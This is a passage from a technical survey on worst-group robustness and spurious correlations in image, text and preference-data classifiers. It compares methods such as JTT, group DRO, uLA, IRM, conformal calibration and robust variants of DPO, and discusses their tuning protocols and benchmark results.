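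An edit can also go wrong by changing the core feature but keeping the old label, for example by replacing the bird along with the background. The acceptable share of such edits depends on what remains uncovered. If the core feature matches the label 95 per cent of the time and only lighting is uncovered, logistic regression keeps every group correct as long as fewer than 5.6 per cent of the accepted edits are bad. If everything is covered, the limit is 50 per cent.

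Interpolation can remove this tolerance. Suppose that the core feature and one uncovered spurious feature always match the label in the original data, and let $w_c$ and $w_s$ be their contributions to the score. If we ignore the covered features, a correct example has a margin of $w_s + w_c$. A bad edit has a margin of $w_s - w_c$, because its core feature now contradicts its label. The max-margin classifier maximises the smaller of the two, so it sets $w_c$ to zero. It relies entirely on the spurious feature and fails whenever that feature misleads. In Alavi's simulation, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero as soon as the model fitted it. Regularisation restored some tolerance, and one genuine example in which the uncovered feature is misleading can also do so.

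Alavi tested these predictions on a version of Waterbirds in which both the background and a watermark were spurious. Editing only the backgrounds lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent. Editing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 per cent. When only backgrounds were edited and 5 per cent of the edits were bad, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4 per cent, or to 47.2 per cent when the network interpolated. The model had predicted a tolerance of 10 per cent bad edits here. Alavi reached a better estimate, 3 per cent, only after seeing this failure and allowing for the unequal class sizes.

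The full procedure, PEEL, tests which candidate edits change the current model's score more than irrelevant edits do. It checks a sample of them for changes to the core feature, retrains on the edits that pass, and repeats. Another version proposes candidates by comparing images the model finds difficult with images it classifies confidently. The table compares this version with ERM and with a method that retrains the last layer on group-labelled validation data. UrbanCars is a car dataset in which both the background and a nearby object are spurious:

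| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| Last layer retrained with group labels | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 |
| PEEL with exact edits | 93.5 | 94.1 | not available |
| PEEL with generated edits | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 |

The exact edits came from a short library of the operations that define the benchmarks' spurious features, such as swapping the background. PEEL only had to choose among them, so whoever built the library had already supplied most of the outside information. With generated edits, an image editor had to make each change. It rarely damaged the main object, but only 14 to 43 per cent of the accepted edits changed the true background type.

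## How the methods perform, and the group labels used to tune them

A developer can use outside information about groups in the training objective, or in choosing the learning rate, the strength of regularisation and when to stop training. For these choices, most methods that train without group labels still use a validation set that has them, and much of their reported success depends on it.

### Tuning with and without group labels

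Liu and colleagues measured how much JTT and two other methods depend on group labels for tuning. They chose each method's settings once by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once by average accuracy, which requires no group labels.

| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by worst group |
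|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

ERM scored 72.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 47.2 on CelebA in the same study, so all three methods did worse than ERM when tuned without group labels. On Waterbirds, JTT scored 14 points above ERM with the labels and 10 points below it without them. The comparison is slightly unfair to the three methods, because Liu and colleagues also tuned ERM by worst-group accuracy.

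Tuning by average accuracy typically selected weaker regularisation and longer training, both of which reduce the effect of reweighting. A developer who tunes this way also has no reason to accept JTT's main drawback, which on Waterbirds is a fall in average accuracy from 97.3 to 93.3 per cent.

The labelled validation set can be small. JTT still reached 86.9 per cent with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), but 76.0 per cent with a twentieth (about 60). On CelebA, a twentieth (993 images) was enough. Labelling a hundred images takes little work, but Liu and colleagues point out that someone must first know which spurious correlation to label. The hospital that had not thought of chest drains would not have known to label X-rays for them.

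### A comparison under one protocol

Tuning by worst-group accuracy is still common. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, used it to choose the settings and checkpoint for every method, including methods designed to work without group labels. Their own method, SCER, adds two terms to the group DRO loss. One penalises alignment of the classifier's weights with the average difference between backgrounds within a class, and the other rewards alignment with the difference between classes on the same background.

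The table gives part of the comparison by Park and colleagues, who followed the protocol of the benchmark in "Change is Hard". Most of the baseline figures come from that benchmark. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and cats tend to appear indoors. Last-layer retraining fits only the network's final layer, using group-labelled held-out data.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Group labels used to fit the model | Group labels used for selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Colored MNIST |
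|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | Yes | 69.1 | 62.6 | 82.6 | 30.9 |
| CVaR | None | Yes | 75.5 | 64.1 | 84.6 | 30.9 |
| Learning from Failure | None | Yes | 75.2 | 53.0 | 73.1 | 4.1 |
| JTT | None | Yes | 72.0 | 70.0 | 83.6 | 65.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out data | Yes | 91.0 | 90.4 | 85.4 | 67.3 |
| Group DRO | Training data | Yes | 78.6 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| SCER | Training data | Yes | 91.2 | 91.4 | 86.7 | 73.6 |

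The three methods that train without group labels gained only 3 to 6 points over ERM on Waterbirds, even when group labels were used for selection. On CelebA they ranged from 10 points worse to 7 points better. JTT's gains are far smaller than the 14 and 34 points in its original study, and its accuracy on CelebA had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. The search range does not obviously explain the smaller gains. On Waterbirds, the first network could train for 20 to 80 per cent of the default of about 113 passes through the data, which includes the 40 to 60 passes that had worked best for Liu and colleagues.

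A shared protocol can also disadvantage a method. Group DRO reached only 78.6 per cent on Waterbirds in this table, against 91.4 in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. The table therefore compares the methods under one tuning procedure, not necessarily at their best. Combining figures from different papers would be worse, because the tuning procedures would differ too. Gourabathina and colleagues mark how each method uses labels, but they take their baseline figures partly from a common benchmark and partly from the methods' own papers.

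Validation data can also provide information about the groups without labelling them. In Park and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in at least 80 per cent of the training images but only half of the validation images. A model that relies on colour has low average accuracy on that validation set, so even a developer who tunes by average accuracy is using information about the shift.

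### Selecting a model without group labels

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues argue in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) that group labels remain crucial for model selection. They cite Asgari and colleagues' earlier finding that many recent methods lost much of their robust accuracy without these labels, as also happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Their alternative, uLA, replaces the labels with the predictions of a deliberately limited classifier.

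The developer first pretrains a network on unlabelled images by self-supervised learning, which sets the network tasks such as recognising two altered copies of the same image. A linear classifier trained on its frozen features then gives predictions $\hat y_{\text{bias}}$, which should reflect the spurious feature. Finally, the developer trains the deployed network $h$ with

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid \hat y_{\text{bias}}(x))\big),$$

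where $\hat p$ measures how often each label accompanies each biased prediction in the training data, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose 95 per cent of the images that the biased classifier labels as landbirds are landbirds. With $\eta = 1$, the second term adds −0.05 to the landbird score and −3.0 to the waterbird score. If $h$ scores the two labels equally, the combined model already gives a 95 per cent probability of landbird, so learning the background again would not lower the loss. To lower it, $h$ must learn features that distinguish the remaining waterbirds. At test time the developer drops the second term and uses $h$ alone.

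The developer also uses the biased predictions to select a model. They divide the validation set by true label and biased prediction, measure accuracy in each part and choose the model with the highest average or the highest minimum. This works only if the biased classifier makes errors on the validation data that resemble those of the minority. In one experiment on corrupted photographs, the criterion correlated with balanced test accuracy at 0.82 when the biased classifier used self-supervised features and at 0.69 when it came from ordinary supervised training. Tsirigotis and colleagues explain that a supervised network may fit the whole training set, and the criterion then approaches ordinary accuracy.

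uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1 per cent on Waterbirds and 86.5 per cent on CelebA without using group labels at any stage. Tsirigotis and colleagues list 86.0 and 81.1 per cent for JTT tuned with group labels. Pretraining alone does not explain uLA's result on CelebA, because ordinary fine-tuning of the pretrained network was not much better there than training from scratch.

The size of the gain depends on which ERM result is the baseline. Their table lists 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds for ERM with group-labelled selection, a figure from an earlier paper, and 72.6 for ERM without it. But Liu and colleagues obtained the same 72.6 with group-labelled selection. So two ERM baselines on the same dataset can differ by as much as JTT's whole reported gain.

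The impossibility result for pooled data also applies to this criterion. In the example with two worlds, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so a biased classifier would follow colour. A classifier that uses shape is right 75 per cent of the time in every part of the validation set. A classifier that uses colour is right only where the biased prediction is correct, so its minimum accuracy across the parts is zero. The criterion therefore selects shape in both worlds, which is the wrong choice when colour is the core feature.

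A simpler criterion is accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels. Yang and colleagues found it surprisingly effective in "Change is Hard". It can help when the neglected group belongs to a class with low accuracy, but it cannot detect a group's low accuracy when high accuracy on another group in the same class offsets it in the average.

### Combinations missing from training

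Methods that reweight data also assume that every group appears in the training set. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this with photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object. The task was to name the object's shape. Each shape appeared in training in only some of six colours, while the test set contained every combination equally often. A model that recognises all the combinations it has seen and none of the others would score exactly the percentage in the first row:

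| Balanced test accuracy (%) | 2 colours per shape | 3 colours | 4 colours | 5 colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test combinations seen in training | 33.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| ERM | 31.9 | 47.7 | 71.9 | 83.1 |
| JTT | 31.9 | 48.9 | 67.8 | 83.3 |
| Group DRO | 31.2 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 82.2 |
| uLA | 59.6 | 80.5 | 91.1 | 98.1 |

Reweighting cannot help a group that has no examples, so group DRO did no better than ERM even with correct group labels. Another method, which also adjusts the scores using a biased network, reached 94.6 per cent with five colours but did worse than ERM with fewer. The validation set was missing the same combinations as the training set, so group labels could not help with selection either.

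Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute uLA's improvement over ERM here to self-supervised pretraining, which suggests that better features can help with missing groups in a way that reweighting cannot. The biased predictions do not explain the improvement, since accuracy rose considerably when they gave the same procedure the true colours instead.

Park and colleagues removed one of the four groups from Colored MNIST. Worst-group accuracy was 9.7 per cent for ERM, 44.1 for group DRO and 59.6 for SCER. This test is easier in one respect, because the developer can still choose a model that handles the missing group using a colour-balanced validation set.

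### Class balancing and last-layer retraining

The simplest baseline gives each class the same total weight. In Waterbirds this raises the weight of waterbirds on land from 1.2 to about 2.5 per cent, because waterbirds are the rarer class. In CelebA it raises the weight of blond men from 0.9 to 2.8 per cent. It has no effect when the classes are already the same size.

Balanced softmax, which corrects the model's scores for class frequencies during training, follows this pattern in Park and colleagues' results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6 to 83.3 per cent on CelebA, a larger gain than with CVaR, Learning from Failure or JTT. It rose from 69.1 to 74.1 on Waterbirds and only from 30.9 to 33.3 on Colored MNIST, where the classes are almost equal in size. A method presented as finding hidden groups should therefore have to outperform both class balancing and ERM.

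It can be hard to tell what information a method used. They list simple reweighting among the methods that need no group labels, and describe its weights as depending on class frequency. But it scored 73.4 per cent on Colored MNIST, where class weights would barely differ from ERM's, so the weights almost certainly depended on the groups.

Last-layer retraining assumes that a network trained by ERM has already learned the core features but gives them too little weight. The developer replaces the network's final linear layer and freezes the rest. In the best-known version, deep feature reweighting, the developer fits the new layer on held-out data with group labels, after reducing every group to the size of the smallest. A strong $\ell_1$ penalty sets many of the new layer's weights to zero. For a ResNet50 and two classes, this layer has only about 2,000 weights.

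The method trains a new last layer on frozen features instead of retraining the network, so it can only use what those features contain. It still came within a point of SCER on Waterbirds and CelebA in the table above, but on Colored MNIST it scored 67.3 per cent against 73.1 for group DRO.

### Wrong group labels

Last-layer retraining is sensitive to errors in the group labels. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analyse a case with two equal classes and two backgrounds, in which each of the two minority groups has a share $\pi_0$ of the data. The background label is wrong with probability $p$. The apparent share of each minority group is then

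$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac12 - \pi_0\right).$$

The second term counts majority examples with the wrong background label. If $\pi_0$ is 2.5 per cent and 5 per cent of the background labels are wrong, the two terms are equal, so half of the supposed minority examples belong to the majority. A developer who balances the four apparent groups wants each true minority group to have 25 per cent of the weight. It actually has

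$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\,\pi_0^{(p)}} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\left(\tfrac12-\pi_0^{(p)}\right)},$$

which is 12.6 per cent in this example. With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, it is 8.2 per cent, and with 50 per cent wrong it returns to the original 2.5. Small error rates matter because the majority is so much larger that its few mislabelled members can equal the whole minority.

Stromberg and colleagues prove that, as $p$ rises to one half, worst-group accuracy declines smoothly to that of ERM. The proof covers linear classifiers with squared loss and groups with the same symmetric spread around different averages. With unlimited data, removing majority examples and giving more weight to minority examples produce the same classifier, so neither is safer. In practice, they found that removing examples made the results more variable.

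Their alternative, regularised annotation of domains (RAD), does not use the background labels. It fits a linear classifier to the frozen features with a very strong $\ell_1$ penalty, which limits it to a few features. On unbalanced data these should be the spurious ones. RAD treats the examples this classifier gets wrong as the minority, then fits a second linear classifier to all the data, giving those examples extra weight. This is JTT's procedure applied only to the last layer, with the $\ell_1$ penalty in place of early stopping.

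Stromberg and colleagues report that RAD outperformed leading methods that use group labels on several public datasets when only 5 per cent of the training labels for the spurious attribute were wrong. They cite evidence that human class labels for images can have error rates of up to 40 per cent, and expect similar problems with attributes such as background. Their argument is about errors in training labels, and they still assume that a developer usually needs a small, correctly labelled validation set to choose settings.

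### Older benchmarks and larger pretrained models

Broad comparisons had raised doubts about specialised methods before these studies. In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a suite that gave each domain-generalisation method the same random search over settings. They found that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the alternatives, and argued that a method without a rule for model selection is incomplete. In 2022, Pfohl and colleagues compared robust objectives on hospital records and found that, with few exceptions, no method did better than ordinary training for every patient subgroup they examined. "Change is Hard" found in 2023 that existing algorithms helped with some kinds of subpopulation shift but not others.

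More recent work starts from much larger pretrained networks, which changes the baseline. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) compares methods on frozen features from CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions. Worst-group accuracy on Living-17, a dataset with 17 classes of living things, was as follows:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
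| CLIP without further training | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| ERM | 53.3 | 84.0 |
| JTT | 44.0 | 78.7 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 65.0 | 85.0 |

The larger network improved ERM by 31 points. The paper's own method added 12 points with the smaller network but only one with the larger. JTT was worse than ERM with both networks, but slightly better with both on a second dataset, BAR. The researchers again used worst-group validation accuracy to select models, except on BAR, which has no validation set. There they used the last checkpoint.

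Replacing the network has a similar effect on last-layer retraining. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) applied it to four frozen networks on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 81.2 per cent with a ResNet50 and 94.9 per cent with DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. As in the TabPFN experiments described earlier, a strong pretrained model does not make every robust objective useful, and a gain over an older ERM baseline may disappear with a better network.

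The benchmarks limit what any of these results can show, because researchers know the spurious feature in each dataset and can label it, while the methods are meant for developers who cannot. Tsirigotis and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks differ from real situations, where nobody knows which attributes are spurious or which combinations are missing.

### IRM on several shortcuts in text

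*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, a study from November 2026, tests whether the performance of invariant risk minimisation depends on how a spurious correlation arises. The researchers created correlations in three ways: inserting a word chosen to match the label, inserting a word that shared a hidden cause with the label, and selecting examples so that an existing feature matched the label. Each correlation differed in strength between two training environments and was reversed in the test data.

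They applied each mechanism to book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. ERM and IRM trained the same linear classifier on frozen features from DistilBERT, a small language model. The table gives test accuracy for ERM, then IRM:

| Source of the correlation | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word that follows the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
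| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selective sampling | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better than ERM in all nine cases, but on validation data that resembled the training set, it scored 2 to 12 points lower in all nine. A developer who chose between the two by ordinary validation accuracy would therefore always have picked ERM. IRM's accuracy tended to rise as the difference in correlation strength between environments grew, and with no difference it behaved like ERM.

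Two further tests used less artificial correlations. In one, which used a collection of biographies, the researchers paired professions such as physician and nurse and resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype for 99 per cent of people in one environment and 80 per cent in the other. When the test data reversed the stereotype, average accuracy over ten pairs rose from 43.4 per cent with ERM to 78.8 per cent with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, where the text offers fewer cues other than gender to tell them apart. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4 to 47.1 per cent, still slightly below chance.

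The second test inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. ERM's accuracy was 87.0 per cent when the name matched the sentiment and 57.4 when it did not. With a strong penalty, IRM scored 72.6 and 67.1 respectively, but on unaltered reviews it scored 71.6 to ERM's 75.9. With a weaker penalty, IRM was slightly more accurate than ERM across all three kinds of review combined, but the penalty removed much less of the dependence on names. The best penalty therefore depends on how often misleading names will occur, which cannot be determined from the training data.

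This design isolates the effect of the objective, because both methods train the same weights on the same features. The results show that IRM can reject several kinds of shortcut when the environments expose them. But the researchers built the environments around a shortcut they already knew, so the results are weak evidence of how IRM would perform in environments that a developer happens to have. In earlier work on natural language inference, which the study cites, IRM helped little when the environments were ordinary text genres. The study also leaves open how IRM behaves when the whole language model is trained, since a flexible network can satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut.

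### Coverage of the worst group

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels rather than a single label, and its *coverage* is the fraction of cases in which the set contains the correct one. To aim for 90 per cent coverage, a developer gives each labelled calibration example a score, such as one minus the probability the model assigns to its correct label, and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of these scores. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

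This controls average coverage, which can hide the same disparities as average accuracy. With CLIP features on Waterbirds, Octadion and colleagues found that an ERM classifier's sets contained the right label for 89 per cent of all test images but only 51 per cent of the worst group. If that group has a share $\pi$ of the data, its shortfall from the target is exactly

$$(1-\pi)\,\big(\text{coverage of everyone else} - \text{coverage of the group}\big).$$

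If a group makes up 2.5 per cent of the data and everyone else has 91 per cent coverage, overall coverage can meet a 90 per cent target even though the group's coverage is 51 per cent. The group then falls short of the target by $0.975 \times 0.40 = 0.39$.

The remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. Octadion and colleagues compared this with robust training on the Waterbirds and CelebA datasets, using four frozen networks and five ways of training the last layer. Worst-group coverage varied by up to 36 percentage points between training methods with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. In the example above, separate thresholds raised the ERM classifier's worst-group coverage from 51 to 85 per cent without retraining.

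Retraining a whole ResNet50 on Waterbirds produced the same pattern. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6 to 73.8 per cent. Across three training objectives, worst-group coverage varied by 25 points with a shared threshold but by only 0.4 points with separate thresholds.

These results do not make robust training unnecessary. As Octadion and colleagues acknowledge, separate thresholds reach roughly the target coverage by construction, however poor the classifier is. They return more labels when the classifier is unreliable. In the CLIP example, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels. Only two labels are possible, so at least 28 per cent of the larger sets contained both and gave no information about the bird. With separate thresholds, the best robust method gave the worst group smaller sets than ERM in five of six comparisons, though the evidence was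 too weak to rank the methods.

The study also covers only two tasks, each with two classes and a known binary attribute. The researchers excluded 33 of 200 training runs because worst-group accuracy was too low. Their ResNet50 baselines were well below published results: ERM scored 51.0 per cent on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6 per cent elsewhere.

Setting a separate threshold for each group also requires group information. Octadion and colleagues predicted the background or gender from the network's features, and in 30 of 34 cases worst-group coverage stayed within two points of the result with true groups. Training that predictor still required attribute labels on the training set. When the data describe people, the predictor also infers a sensitive attribute that they may not have disclosed. The researchers recommend this only when the operator already holds the attribute lawfully or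 uses the inference solely for an internal audit.

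## Unlabelled groups in human preference data

Developers train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. These people often disagree, and the data usually do not record which group each person belongs to. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *DARC* that standard training then averages over people who disagree for systematic reasons. Several recent methods replace this average with a worst case. The setting differs from Waterbirds, where every image has one correct label, because two people can give opposite labels to the same pair of answers and each be right about what they prefer.

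### Direct preference optimisation

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ an annotator preferred and the answer $y_l$ the annotator rejected. In the usual model, the Bradley-Terry model, each answer has a reward $r(x,y)$, and an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$.

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model $r$ to the comparisons. It then trains the language model $\pi$ to maximize the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before preference training. This objective is maximized when $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

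Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Solving the last expression for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, which leaves the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

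DPO is therefore ERM with the logistic loss, and $m$ is the log-odds that the model gives to the annotator's choice. Any of the worst-case objectives described earlier can replace the average loss.

### A minority view or a labelling error

Suppose 90 per cent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B and 10 per cent prefer B. Let $a$ be the model's log-odds for A. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-a})$ for each person who prefers A and $\ln(1+e^{a})$ for each who prefers B. The average loss is lowest when the model gives A a 90 per cent chance of being preferred, which means $a = \ln 9$. The loss is then 0.105 for each person who prefers A and 2.303 for each who prefers B.

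CVaR at level 0.1 depends only on the hardest tenth of the data. While $a$ is positive, that tenth consists of the people who chose B, so training lowers $a$. If $a$ were negative, the hardest tenth would consist of people who chose A, and training would raise it. Training therefore ends at $a = 0$, where both losses are $\ln 2$, or 0.693. The minority's loss has fallen by 1.609 and the majority's has risen by 0.588.

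Now suppose that everyone prefers A, but 10 per cent of the labels are random errors. The data are the same, so CVaR again ends at $a=0$. The model no longer favours A, even though everyone prefers it, and nobody benefits. A method designed for noisy labels that corrected for a known error rate of 10 per cent would instead raise $a$ without limit, because after the correction all the evidence favours A.

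Robust preference training protects a minority only if the dissenting labels come from that minority rather than from labelling errors, and pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the two. Recording who made each choice would help, even without group labels. Someone who prefers A to B but errs at random 10 per cent of the time would choose B on five such comparisons in a row only once in 100,000 times, whereas a member of a minority that consistently prefers B would do so every time.

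Even when the minority is real, a lower loss does not mean that its members get the answer they want. The log-odds $a$ in the loss include the factor $\beta$, so training to $a = \ln 9$ multiplies the reference model's odds of producing A rather than B by $9^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplier is about 3.5 billion, and the trained model almost never answers B. At $a = 0$, the trained model has the same odds as the reference model. If those odds favoured A by 20 to 1, the minority would still get A 95 per cent of the time.

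### Balls around the preference data

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, optimize for the worst case over all distributions of comparisons within a given distance of the training data. They present two methods, each using a different measure of distance.

KLDPO uses a KL ball. Its practical version weights each comparison in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the DPO loss, as in exponential tilting with $t = 1/\tau$. In the example with two answers, and with the weights held fixed during each gradient step, training settles at

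$$a = \frac{\ln 9}{1+1/\tau}.$$

With $\tau=1$, the model gives A a 75 per cent chance of being preferred, instead of 90 per cent. At $\beta = 0.1$, that chance still multiplies the odds of producing A by 59,049. With $\tau = 0.1$, the chance falls to 55 per cent.

WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another. Its uncertainty set can therefore include comparisons that are absent from the data but resemble ones in it. In practice, Xu and colleagues add to the DPO loss a penalty proportional to the root mean square of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. This discourages models whose loss changes sharply when the input changes slightly. The penalty approximates the worst case for a radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Like a shrinking χ² ball, it is therefore not designed to cover a minority whose share stays fixed.

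In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset. A reward model called ArmoRM scored ten answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the training pair. KLDPO with $\tau = 0.01$ scored 0.75 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 0.62 for DPO. It also scored higher than DPO on a mathematics test (0.22 against 0.03) but lower on a test of multistep reasoning (0.36 against 0.44). Because a single reward model supplied every preference, the gains are in general ability rather than in protection for a minority.

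Another experiment comes closer to a change of population. The researchers trained GPT-2 on preferences from a reward that weighted fear at 0.9 and anger at 0.1, then shifted the weight towards anger in the evaluation. DPO's performance fell substantially, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, put the KL ball around the preference probabilities themselves, such as the 90 per cent for A. They look for a language model with the highest worst-case win rate against any competitor. The ball is meant to cover both estimation error and differences between annotators. To include a population in which everyone prefers B, it needs a radius of $\ln 10$, or 2.3. But the divergence is summed over all pairs of answers to a prompt, so including a minority that reverses the majority's view on six pairs, each split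 90 to 10, takes a radius of 13.8. A ball that large also contains many patterns of preference that no real population holds.

### Uncertain labels and rankings

A different kind of uncertainty set keeps the prompts and answers fixed and lets the adversary change the recorded choice. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of set for rankings of $K$ answers. It starts from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all $K$ answers, then the best of the rest, and so on. With two answers, the Plackett–Luce loss is the DPO loss.

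For each recorded ranking, the adversary may move a probability of up to $\rho$ to other rankings, which is a total-variation ball of radius $\rho$. The worst-case loss is

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{recorded ranking}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}} \ell.$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking reverses the model's own order. Sorting the answers from the lowest score to the highest therefore finds it without a slow search through all $K!$ rankings.

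With two answers, this amounts to letting the adversary flip each label with probability up to $\rho$. The table gives the chance of A being preferred that each objective leads the model to assign:

| Objective | 90% of annotators choose A | All annotators choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss (DPO) | 90% | 100% |
| CVaR at level 0.1 | 50% | 100% |
| KLDPO, $\tau = 1$ | 75% | 100% |
| Label flips, $\rho = 0.05$ | 85.5% | 95% |
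| Label flips, $\rho = 0.1$ | 81% | 90% |

CVaR and KLDPO can only reweight choices that somebody made, so they have no effect when everyone agrees. The label-flip objective treats unanimous data as if some people had disagreed, which makes the model less confident everywhere without identifying the comparisons on which a minority dissents.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers to each prompt. They corrupted some training rankings and measured how well the model's ranking agreed with the original ones on held-out data. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none on balance. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

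| Kendall's τ | Original rankings | 40% with the closest pair swapped | All with a lower-ranked answer moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.316 | 0.291 | 0.039 |
| KLDPO | 0.331 | 0.318 | −0.016 |
| Plackett–Luce, not robust | 0.362 | 0.348 | 0.103 |
| Plackett–Luce, $\rho = 0.05$ | 0.347 | 0.356 | 0.146 |
| Plackett–Luce, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.340 | 0.333 | 0.076 |

A small radius helped when the rankings were corrupted, but the larger one did worse than no robustness in all three columns. A model does better on this test if it does not learn from the altered rankings. If those rankings had been the sincere views of a minority, the same improvement would have meant that the model had learned less from that minority.

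### Three levels of uncertainty

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine three kinds of change in one uncertainty set:

- **Groups.** The shares of the groups may differ from their shares in training by up to a fixed total-variation distance.
- **Prompts.** Within each group, the numerical representations of the prompts may shift by a limited Wasserstein distance.
- **Preferences.** For each pair of answers, the label may flip with probability up to $\rho$.

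The preference part adds $\rho m$ to the DPO loss whenever the log-odds $m$ are positive. The loss on a single comparison is then lowest at $m = \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ instead of at infinity. At $\rho = 0.1$ this is $\ln 9$, the same log-odds that DPO reaches when a tenth of annotators disagree. Training alternates between perturbing the prompts to raise the loss, moving weight to the groups with the highest losses, and updating the model.

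TPO needs groups, but they need not be populations of people. For their main experiment, Jian and Yang used short social-media texts labelled by emotion and divided the data into six clusters by the content of the prompts and answers. The clusters' shares ranged from 40 to 3 per cent in training and were equal in the test. The researchers chose TPO's settings by average accuracy on validation data. Accuracy here is the share of pairs that the model orders correctly:

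| Accuracy in the worst cluster (%) | Clusters used in training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 76.2 | 83.4 |
| Dr.DPO, designed for noisy comparisons | No | 77.1 | 79.9 |
| WDPO | No | 78.9 | 80.9 |
| TPO, group part only | Yes | 76.8 | 83.4 |
| TPO | Yes | 81.7 | 83.5 |

This experiment measures worst-group outcomes for methods trained without group labels, and the results are mixed. WDPO and Dr.DPO did better than DPO with the Qwen model but worse with the LLaMA model. The group part of TPO made little difference by itself. With Qwen, the prompt part alone reached 80.4 per cent, so most of TPO's gain there probably came from making the model less sensitive to wording.

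The clusters also differ from the minority in the example with two answers. The same reward formula, a weighted sum of scores for anger and fear, determined the preferred answer in every cluster, so the worst cluster contained texts that were harder to judge, not people with different values.

### When annotators' groups are known

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to the DPO loss, using labelled groups of annotators.

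Group labels would resolve the ambiguity in the two-answer example. If the people who chose B form a labelled group, the worst-group loss is lowest at $a=0$, as with CVaR. If the B choices are instead random errors spread evenly over the groups, every group has the same 90 per cent majority for A, and the worst-group loss is lowest at $a=\ln 9$.

Ramesh and colleagues also add the group to the prompt. The model can then learn to give A to one group and B to the other, so both groups' losses can fall below 0.693. This requires knowing the annotator's group during training and the user's group at deployment.

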